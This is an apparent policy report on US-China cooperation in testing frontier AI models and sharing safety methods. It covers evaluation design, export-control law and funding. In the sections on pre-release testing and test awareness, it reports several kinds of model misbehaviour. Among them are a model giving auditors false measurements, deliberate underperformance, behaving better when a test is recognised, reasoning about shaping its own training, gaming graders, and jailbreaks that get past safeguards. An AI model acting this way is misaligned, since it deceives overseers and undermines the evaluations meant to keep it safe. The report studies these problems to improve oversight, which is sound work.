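Waiting until the weights are released gives testers access to the model, but their results come late. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, when anyone who wanted a copy could already have downloaded it. CAISI judged the model's safeguards to be mixed, but a downloader can remove even good safeguards by retraining the model. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards before they measure anything. They could give a skilled team a fixed budget to train out the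 refusals, which would produce a model closer to what a determined attacker would have.

### Inviting a tester before release

A developer that lets outsiders test a model before release can still act on what they find. OpenAI had Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, test GPT-5 before release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than an earlier model, o3, but would still give auditors false measurements. GPT-5 also sometimes underperformed deliberately in tests to avoid losing abilities.

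Tencent and DeepSeek have now paid for outside testing too, and Z.ai had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before Z.ai did. Yet a month after the release, Anthropic's researchers were getting past the safeguards with simple tricks. Z.ai had added testing, but it had apparently not set a standard that the safeguards had to meet before it released the weights.

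The tester needs an early copy of the model, a version with safeguards off to show what the model can do, and a full record of its reasoning to help explain why it behaved as it did. The developer has to trust the tester with all this and may have to delay a launch. The developer usually also chooses and pays the tester, which gives it some control over what the public learns. A funder can reduce that control by paying the tester directly, on condition that the developer and tester agree, before anyone knows the results, on what the tester may publish.

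### Running the same test in two countries

When two institutes run a test together or in parallel, each can catch the other's mistakes, and neither has to rely on the other's honesty. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, have run several joint tests. In one, testers from countries including Singapore, Japan and Britain tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The languages included Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part.

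China was not among the network's founding members. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this unfortunate. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. A Chinese institute could adopt those practices now without joining.

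Some Chinese experts want to take part in the testing itself. According to Concordia AI, a report from the World Internet Conference, an event run by China's main AI regulator, criticizes cross-border tests of frontier models for including only a small group of countries. The report proposes shared tools and testing platforms under the United Nations. That would bring in more countries, but it would be slow, and the United States has said that governing AI is not the UN's business.

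Access to closed models is a harder problem. The British and American institutes tested American models with the safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot do without the developer's help. Chinese testers would not get that help soon. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. For now, a test that includes a Chinese institute would have to use open-weight models, so it could not cover the most dangerous American models.

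Two honest laboratories can run the same benchmark differently. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the company replaced some of the anti-cheating checks in SWE-Marathon, a coding benchmark, because they were rejecting valid solutions. That may be a good reason, but a laboratory that kept the original checks would be running a slightly different test.

### Recognising each other's results

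Mutual recognition goes further, because each country accepts the other's result in place of its own. Governments do this for some electrical goods and medicines after inspecting each other's laboratories. This appeals to developers because they can pay for one test and sell in two markets. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen called only for exploring the idea for AI.

A certificate from CAICT is the closest thing China has to a result that others could recognise. In July 2025 it published an evaluation of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine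 as medium and two as high.

These are serious tests, but most of CAICT's work has had a different purpose from Western institutes' work. Its researchers say that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This focus may be changing. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT's revised benchmark of February 2026 added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of these additions.

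The two governments would also disagree about what counts as failing. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek tested its models for hijacking and jailbreaking, but also counted how often they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models did this four times as often as American models. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese. A Chinese examiner could fail a model for censoring too little, so any recognition would have to cover only subjects on which both governments want the same answer, such as help with attacks on power grids.

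The American institute is an awkward partner for other reasons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the institute's new name, lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The institute's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, so it requires no test that a Chinese certificate could replace. Formal recognition between the two countries before 2029 seems very unlikely, perhaps one chance in 20. China and Singapore, or China and Britain, might manage a narrow version sooner.

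### Models that recognise a test

All four arrangements rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, checked this in 2026 with a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. The laboratory measured *evaluation awareness*, or how often a model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, GLM 5.1 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80 per cent, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning.

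If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use, its real rate of misbehaviour is m/(1 − p), where p is the share of tests it recognises and m is the share in which it misbehaves. An observed rate of 4 per cent would then mean a real rate of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and 20 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Real models are less consistent than this, but a ranking based on observed rates alone could still favour the model that is best at recognising tests.

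*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect more directly in an experiment from November. The pseudonymous researcher gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, but it suggests that the distortion is growing as models improve.

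Counting how often a model mentions the test is an imperfect way to account for test awareness. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the newer model might be less aware or might only be showing it less. Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but still could not assess it properly, because the model was so often aware of the test.

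Anthropic tried a stronger method with that model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's account of suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness. The model then misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without such treatment, though less often than Sonnet 4.5. This method requires access to a model's internals, which only the developer can grant for a closed model. Kimi K2.6 has open weights, so anyone can try the method on it. Although open weights are harder to control, they are easier to examine, and testers of Chinese models should take more advantage of this.

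Apollo's study of GLM-5.3 came from that sort of close reading, in this case of records from standard tests. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training, though nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. In one kind of example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

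Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during training, which would make it an accident. They argue that outsiders should look for it throughout training, since a test of the finished model may come too late. For Z.ai, that would mean letting testers see its training runs, which is far more access than any Chinese developer is known to have allowed. The researchers also urge any developer that finds the habit to say so publicly.

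Tests of ability are distorted in a different way. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code, code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 constantly reasoned about a "grader" in biology tasks, even where none existed. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks, well below what its coding scores suggested. Private tasks reduce the problem of memorisation, but the tester then has to persuade everyone else that the tasks were fair.

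### Whether anyone acts on the result

A bad result can change a developer's behaviour only if it reaches someone whose good opinion the developer needs. CAICT could be influential because it works under the industry ministry, and officials may see details that the public does not. But *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of its published results are anonymous. Customers cannot avoid the two high-risk coding models if they don't know which they are, and each of the three companies can let them assume the models were someone else's. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to register, so a reasonable compromise would be to name a model only if its developer has not fixed the problem after, say, 90 days.

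Naming the model does not guarantee a reaction either. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than American ones, in a year when DeepSeek downloads rose nearly 1,000 per cent. The rise shows that poor safeguards had not deterred customers, but much of it came before the evaluation, so it does not show that they read the result and ignored it. A high hacking score can even be good publicity, because security firms want capable models. Results about safeguards, such as Anthropic's 64 to 100 per cent, are harder to advertise and so are better for pressuring a developer.

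A Chinese company can easily dismiss a bad report from Anthropic or from an American agency that assesses adversaries. A similar conclusion from Japan's institute is harder to dismiss. Testers can also make the charge of bias less plausible by running the same tests on their own side's models and by publishing results favorable to China. Anthropic (2026) ran the same misalignment simulations on DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, its own models and those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. UK AISI reported that leading open models' lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025.

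### A parallel cyber test

UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory would be well matched to study how well open-weight models can attack a defended network. UK AISI's simulated network has no defenders, but Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to build PACEbench, a test that includes real defences such as web application firewalls. None of the seven models in the first PACEbench study got past those defences, though that was in 2025 and the result may be out of date.

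The institutes choose GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so that each country has a model at stake, and proceed as follows:

1. They agree in writing on the exact model files, the tools, the limit of 100 million tokens, the rules against cheating and what counts as a completed attack.
2. They build one practice network together, using only old flaws that software makers have already fixed.
3. Each builds a private network to the same specification and does not show it to the other.
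4. Each removes the models' refusals with the same budget, then gives each model 40 attempts on the practice network and 40 on its private one.
5. They exchange sealed results on the same day, so that neither can adjust its figures to match.

Forty attempts are needed because ten give a very imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. Kimi K3's one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 to about 45 per cent. If a model's true rate is 30 per cent, two institutes making 40 attempts each should get results within 20 percentage points of each other about 95 per cent of the time. A bigger difference on the practice network would suggest that they had run the method differently. If their results agree on the practice network but differ on the private networks, one private network is probably harder than the other.

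The two sides would share the method, the software, the scores and the stage at which each attempt failed. They would withhold working attack code, full transcripts and the private networks, and report any new flaw to whoever maintains the affected software. Lawyers would have to check what each side may send. Four testers working for six months would cost about $400,000, and the 320 attempts would add at most $140,000 at Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3.

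A shared biology evaluation would have to withhold much more than a cyber one, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen reveals which steps are difficult. Each institute could write its own questions on harmless procedures that need similar skills, and share only the scoring rules and the final percentages. But then neither could check much of the other's work, so cyber is the better subject for a first attempt.

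If the scores agree and both institutes publish them with the models' names, the method works. A funder of safety practice also wants developers to act on the results. Before the test begins, the institutes should ask Z.ai what it would do if its next model completed half of the attacks, and record the answer. The funding was useful if Z.ai runs the test on that model before releasing the weights and does what it said it would.

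## Sharing safety methods: leakage, precedent and law

A developer whose model does badly in a dangerous-capability evaluation still has to work out how to make it safer, and researchers in another country may already know how. They could easily share their method, but the method may help a rival build a stronger model, and both countries have laws about who may share what with whom. Chinese developers might get the method anyway, because Western researchers publish so much of their work.

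### What there is to share

| What to share | Example | What publications usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard designs | Filtering hacking data out of the training material | Which data to remove, and how much ordinary skill the model loses |
| Test methods | A simulated network for a model to attack | Private test questions, and tricks for getting a model's best performance |
| Incident lessons | How an agent got out of a test environment | Near misses, and which alarms failed |
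| Security practice | Keeping thieves away from unreleased weights | Most of the details, since they would help a thief |
| Alignment research | Training an agent not to cheat its graders | Experiments that failed |

A paper or a piece of open code reaches everyone at no extra cost. A briefing lets people ask questions. On a visit of several weeks, engineers can watch how their hosts do the work, and in joint research they do it themselves. Closer contact passes on more unwritten knowledge, but it also gives each side more chances to learn what the other meant to keep secret.

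Many safety methods already reach China without any special effort. Shanghai AI Laboratory needed no help to run its evaluations on Britain's open software, and Tencent could copy the format of a system card from those American companies post online. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

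Deliberate exchange therefore adds less than one might expect from a list of useful methods. Moonshot and Tencent both limited cyber data in training, so another Chinese developer doesn't need foreign help to come up with the idea. It might need help from a team that has already filtered biology data and knows which removals made the model worse at chemistry, which could save months of trial and error. If the foreign team was going to publish those findings in six months anyway, the exchange only brings the benefit forward by six months. The gain is larger for methods that a company never meant to publish, but its reasons for secrecy may also be reasons not to tell a rival.

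### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks exchange can be worthwhile even if the two governments never sign a binding agreement. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep competing and would reduce risks to protect its own people, whatever the other did. Contact between them would aim to make both countries' systems safer and to show each side what precautions the other takes. Sheehan thinks leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume there isn't any.

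He wants the two countries to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sensitive subjects would go through the official dialogue and the rest through unofficial ones. If a technical discussion looked too risky, the participants could talk about their general approach to testing instead.

Sheehan thinks dialogue can provide useful evidence about what the other side might do, even without trust. An American official cannot verify a Chinese counterpart's statement that China takes a risk "very seriously", but an hour of detailed questions will often show whether the other side has thought about the problem. This seems right, although the people who answer well may have little say over releases.

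Sheehan also rejects any bargain in which China does more on safety in return for more chips. He argues that safety needs sustained interest, which a half-hearted concession won't provide, so the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want. His argument is stronger for research than for simple precautions, because a reluctant company will do poor alignment research but can still delay releasing a model's weights for a month.

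### When a shared method reduces risk

Some methods make a model both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback, the usual example, made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful. Sheehan suggests that if a method would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

He doesn't say what the percentages measure, and the answer depends on that. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that a published model poses a quarter less risk in each month that the world lacks a good defence against it. Suppose "2 percent more capable" refers to Epoch's index, on which Kimi K2.6 scored about 152. Two percent of that is about 3 points, or 2.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. So the method that seemed to have almost no downside would let a Chinese developer reach each dangerous ability 2.6 months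 sooner.

As before, the world is exposed for D − L months, the time defences take minus the capability lag. With a lag of six months, sharing the method has very different effects on different dangers:

- If a defence takes 24 months, exposure grows from 18 months to 20.6, but each month carries a quarter less risk. The total falls by 14 per cent.
- If a defence takes seven months, exposure grows from one month to 3.6. Even with the lower monthly risk, the total becomes 2.7 times as large.
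- If a defence takes three months, it is ready in time either way, and sharing makes no difference.

More generally, if a method removes a fraction s of the monthly risk and speeds up the recipient by a months, sharing it helps only when the existing exposure lasts longer than a(1 − s)/s months. In Sheehan's example, that threshold is 2.6 × 0.75/0.25, or 7.8 months. Sharing therefore looks good for biology, where defences are slow, and bad for a software flaw that most users will patch soon after the ability spreads.

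Open weights make the trade worse, because if a method works by teaching a model to refuse, downloaders can undo it and keep the extra capability. If only 5 of the 25 percentage points survive, exposure would have to last longer than 49 months, and few defences take that long. A developer might also adopt only the part of a method that improves its product, in which case sharing can only add risk.

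Methods that have no effect on general capability, or slightly reduce it, always pass this test. Moonshot's filtering is one example. But developers have less reason to adopt such methods. A Chinese manager may use a method only because it slightly improves capability, even though that gain worries a security official. A funder who insists on no gain will therefore sometimes share methods that no developer wants.

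### Which subjects leak least

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to think about leakage before anyone has numbers. They consider four risks. Joint work might push forward the most advanced AI anywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might reveal sensitive information about something else, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then judge four areas of work:

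| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, or checking claims about a system | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
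| Infrastructure, such as shared software or computing power | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Evaluations rank lower than their supporters might expect because a good test has to bring out the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its answers. A tester who found and shared another such trick would be sharing a way to make models more capable. A precise score for a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to build that skill.

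The ranks for whole areas hide large differences within them. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general testing software such as Inspect. They also think it is less risky for rivals to test the systems that monitor a model than to test the model itself. But verification can be quite intrusive. For example, an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its owner protects it.

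Protocols rank best in Bucknall and colleagues' comparison partly because they only contain what everybody already knows, which makes them safe to share but limits how much anyone learns. The researchers deliberately leave out benefits, so their ranking cannot show what is most worth doing. They also write from one side, since none of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation and one of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues with China. Chinese researchers might be more nervous about verification, since foreigners would want to inspect Chinese data centres.

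### A screening procedure

Universities already ask researchers to check whether a partner has military links or is on a sanctions list. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such checks reveal little about the technology itself. The steps below combine these checks with Bucknall and colleagues' four risks and the calculation above.

1. List everything that would change hands, including code, data, access to models and advice given in conversation. "A workshop on agent safety" is too vague to screen.
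2. Mark what is already public. Sharing it adds almost no leakage, so the only question is whether the effort is worthwhile.
3. Look up the partner and its owners on the American lists, and each remaining item on both countries' export control lists. Stop if a licence would be necessary and nobody has applied for one.
4. Rate each remaining item for the four risks. Remove any item that a hostile partner could use directly, however friendly the actual partner is, because people change jobs and governments can demand files.
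5. Estimate how much risk the method removes, how much of that would survive if the partner publishes its weights, and how many months it would save the partner. Compare a(1 − s)/s with the likely exposure.
6. If the exchange fails, try a less detailed version. A description may do instead of code, or a talk instead of a visit.
7. Write down which practice the exchange should change and when to check.

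Suppose a British university researcher wants to help a Chinese developer monitor the coding agents that do its research. She plans to share a published paper, open code for a monitor, advice on setting the alarms, and 200 private examples of agents trying to sabotage their work. The paper and code pass immediately. The examples fail at step 4 because someone could use them to train an agent that avoids detection. She therefore withholds them and describes the types of sabotage in general terms.

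The advice is harder to judge because good monitoring might let the company trust its agents with more work, which would speed up its research. If that saved half a month and the monitor removed a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.5 × 0.9/0.1, or 4.5 months. The advice passes if dependable control of such agents is likely to arrive more than 4.5 months after the company's agents become dangerous. Any estimate of that gap is a guess, but METR's findings inside American companies suggest that nobody has dependable control yet.

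Two people working on this for six months would cost about $200,000. If they had a 5 per cent chance of getting the developer to adopt monitoring it would not otherwise have adopted, the expected cost per changed practice would be $4 million. The estimate for a carefully designed dialogue aimed at one developer was $5 million, but the inputs are too rough to treat the two figures as different.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

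The United States has faced a similar choice over whether to share devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when such transfers succeed. His cases include American cooperation, and failures to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union, its main enemy. These are coded locks that stop anyone without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962.

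Protecting nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed was a much bigger job. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories spent years working together on guarding and counting it. They could build on some experience from 1988, when each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began technical exchanges in the 1990s, but the United States did not share its locks with China. By then the locks were more complicated and more closely tied to weapon design. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

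*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, identifies complexity and trust as the main factors in Ding's account. A complex technology requires much more trust between the two sides than a simple one, because they have to cooperate closely on technical work and each may expose sensitive information in the process.

Chinese AI developers don't need deliberate exchange to learn simple ideas, such as delaying the release of weights, because they can pick those up from a newspaper. Complex methods, such as monitoring thousands of agents inside a company, might need the kind of contact that American and Russian scientists had, and there isn't enough trust for that now. The best candidates for exchange are methods in between, which take a few days to explain properly but don't require either side to see the other's unreleased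 models. Choosing which biology data to filter is probably one, and deciding when a monitor should raise an alarm may be another.

The comparison has limits. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas many AI safety methods make a model more useful. (A better lock might make a government more willing to keep weapons ready for use, which is a similar but milder problem.) Governments also control their bombs but not most decisions at AI companies, a difference that limits the Pugwash comparison too. And anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Ding's cases are therefore a better guide to who will share safety methods than to how much good the sharing will do.

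They do show that rivals can help each other without being friends, but also that an accusation of theft can end an exchange. American AI companies are already making such accusations. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect attempts to copy their models' abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. An American company that gave Chinese researchers a large set of its model's answers, even for safety research, would be supplying the material for distillation.

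### Concordia AI's visit to American laboratories

Knowledge also travels from China to the United States. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at a private conference in Berkeley and at events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Concordia gave similar briefings to more than a dozen organisations after its first yearly report in 2023.

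The delegation talked about Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

These briefings can do little to improve Chinese practice directly, but they might make frontier leaders hurry less. An OpenAI researcher who knows that Z.ai delayed a release over hacking risks can better answer a colleague who says the Chinese don't care about safety. That would affect only the small part of the Chinese risk share that comes from competition, and only if the researcher's managers listened. But the briefings would cost only a few flights and hotel rooms.

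Concordia cannot commit Chinese companies or the government to anything. The month before, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A visitor from Concordia can usefully explain how Chinese experts view a slowdown, but American staff should not mistake that for an offer.

Western regulators could learn from China too. Sheehan points to its system of registering and testing models, its technical standards, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content. He would not copy the whole regulatory system, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech. Chinese officials can also defend an exchange more easily at home when both sides teach something than when foreigners have come to correct them.

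### Legal limits on the American side

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. They generally exempt published information and basic research that the researchers intend to publish, so an open paper or code library is usually safe. But the rules can restrict other unpublished know-how, and explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as an export to China.

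The Entity List makes the rules stricter for particular organisations. Anyone subject to the rules needs a licence to send a listed organisation even ordinary unpublished technology that other Chinese companies could receive freely. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. An American researcher should therefore ask a lawyer before advising Z.ai, the developer that did most to delay a release this year. The penalties can be serious. Lawfare lists sanctions and criminal prosecution among the government's tools, along with the Entity List itself.

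A partner's owners may matter as well. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The US government suspended the rule for a year that November, so anyone planning an exchange should check whether it is back in force.

The rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026 a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, according to a letter from five Democratic senators quoted in Fortune (2026). The episode shows that the US government is willing to apply export controls to models themselves, so it could block a plan to let Chinese researchers test an unreleased American model even if the company agreed to it.

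### Legal limits on the Chinese side

A Western foundation cannot simply send a grant to a Chinese safety group. A Chinese law in force since 2017 requires a foreign non-profit either to register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or to work through a Chinese partner that files the details of each temporary activity. Chinese organisations and individuals may not take money from a foreign non-profit that has done neither. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, which makes a university a more practical partner than a new charity.

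China has also begun to restrict what its own developers can share. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, and that the draft is routine commerce ministry work and targets no particular country. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the 23 AI entries would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws.

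A Chinese laboratory that helped run a cyber test with a foreign institute might need both kinds of technology. In the parallel test described earlier, the institutes do not share working attack code, which should avoid the outright ban. But Shanghai AI Laboratory might still need permission to share its method for measuring how well a model finds flaws. A biology test might be no easier, because the draft also has five biomedical entries.

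The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore let foreigners query an unreleased model more easily than it could send them the weights. Querying would be enough for simple tests, but not for the closer study that open weights allow.

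The final list is still pending, though EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since 16 October. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop models from going abroad, although it isn't doing so now. If that is right, approval for a joint project may depend less on the list's wording than on relations between the two governments when someone applies.

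Those relations were poor that autumn. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies. But the same statement urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, so the Chinese government apparently still wanted official exchange to continue, at least in public.

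### Whether Western money could discredit the work

If a Western foundation gave millions of dollars to Chinese university groups and think tanks that work on catastrophic risk, the Chinese government might see the funding as a foreign attempt to slow an industry it regards as a national priority. It could then close the groups. It might also start to treat "AI safety" itself as a foreign idea, which would hurt researchers who had never taken foreign money.

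Even a small chance of causing a crackdown could outweigh a grant's benefit. Suppose the grant does one unit of good, and all frontier safety work in China does 50 units a year. A crackdown that stopped the work for two years would lose 100 units, so a 1 per cent chance of causing one would cancel the grant's benefit. Nobody knows the chance, but it presumably rises with the grant's size and visibility.

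The worry has some basis, because foreign support can make a proposal look like a trick. Lee notes that after the American AI leaders called for a slowdown, Chinese state media described the idea as a "Cold War playbook". But those leaders run companies that compete with Chinese ones, and a slowdown would have helped preserve their lead. A guide to testing models for biological risks requires much less of Chinese developers and is useful to them.

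Foreign contact has also given Chinese safety work more standing. The Carnegie Endowment found that when senior Chinese figures joined the Bletchley summit and signed the statement on extinction risk, they helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it ranked below economic growth. They had been invited to take part as equals, which is different from receiving foreign funding. The fear of backlash is therefore a better argument against large Western grants inside China than against contact in general.

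A funder can reduce the danger by paying only for the Western side of an exchange: the British tester's salary, the translation into Chinese and the open code. Chinese institutions can then pay their own staff and choose what to adopt. Hiding the source of the money would be a serious mistake, because Chinese recipients could be breaking the law and the government would have good reason to be suspicious if anyone found out.

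## What work on the frontier leaders offers instead

An outsider who wants to change safety practice at a Chinese developer has to deal with two countries' export rules, a Chinese law on foreign money, and companies that rarely say whether they took any advice. The outsider would avoid most of these problems by trying to change practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead. These companies also reach each dangerous ability first, when nobody has built defences against it and there is no earlier developer to learn from.

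Much of the danger comes from models the public never sees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say AI is growing more powerful much faster than people are learning to control it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe the strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But nobody can download these models, so an evaluator with access to one can learn things no other outsider knows.

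Western actors also have more ways to put pressure on the leaders, through public statements by staff, state investigations and lawsuits. Similar pressure on DeepSeek is hard to imagine. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, in a post that had 172 million views. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, notes that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and that lawsuits seek to make the federal government publish its secret rules for releasing new models.

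### What money and labour buy

Technical safety research includes training a model not to deceive, monitoring what it does, and interpreting its internal activity. The leaders do a lot of this themselves because customers want reliable models. A funder therefore adds most by paying for work the companies have little reason to buy, such as an independent attempt to defeat a monitor a company relies on.

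Outside testing depends more on access than on money. The non-profit METR is funded by donations, so a developer can't punish it for a bad result by cancelling a contract, but can still refuse to let it in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who have much the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had started working with some. At $200,000 a person, a team of five would cost $1 million a year.

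Funders can also pay people to draft laws and standards. California's governor vetoed a strong AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Small advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. Supporting whistleblowers costs even less, since it mostly means providing legal advice before they speak and some income afterwards. However, a funder can't predict when anyone will need that support.

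A researcher can do most of this work without learning Chinese or moving to Beijing. Joining a leading developer's safety team gives the best access to unreleased models, but the researcher gives up independence and may help the company build stronger models faster.

### How crowded the work is

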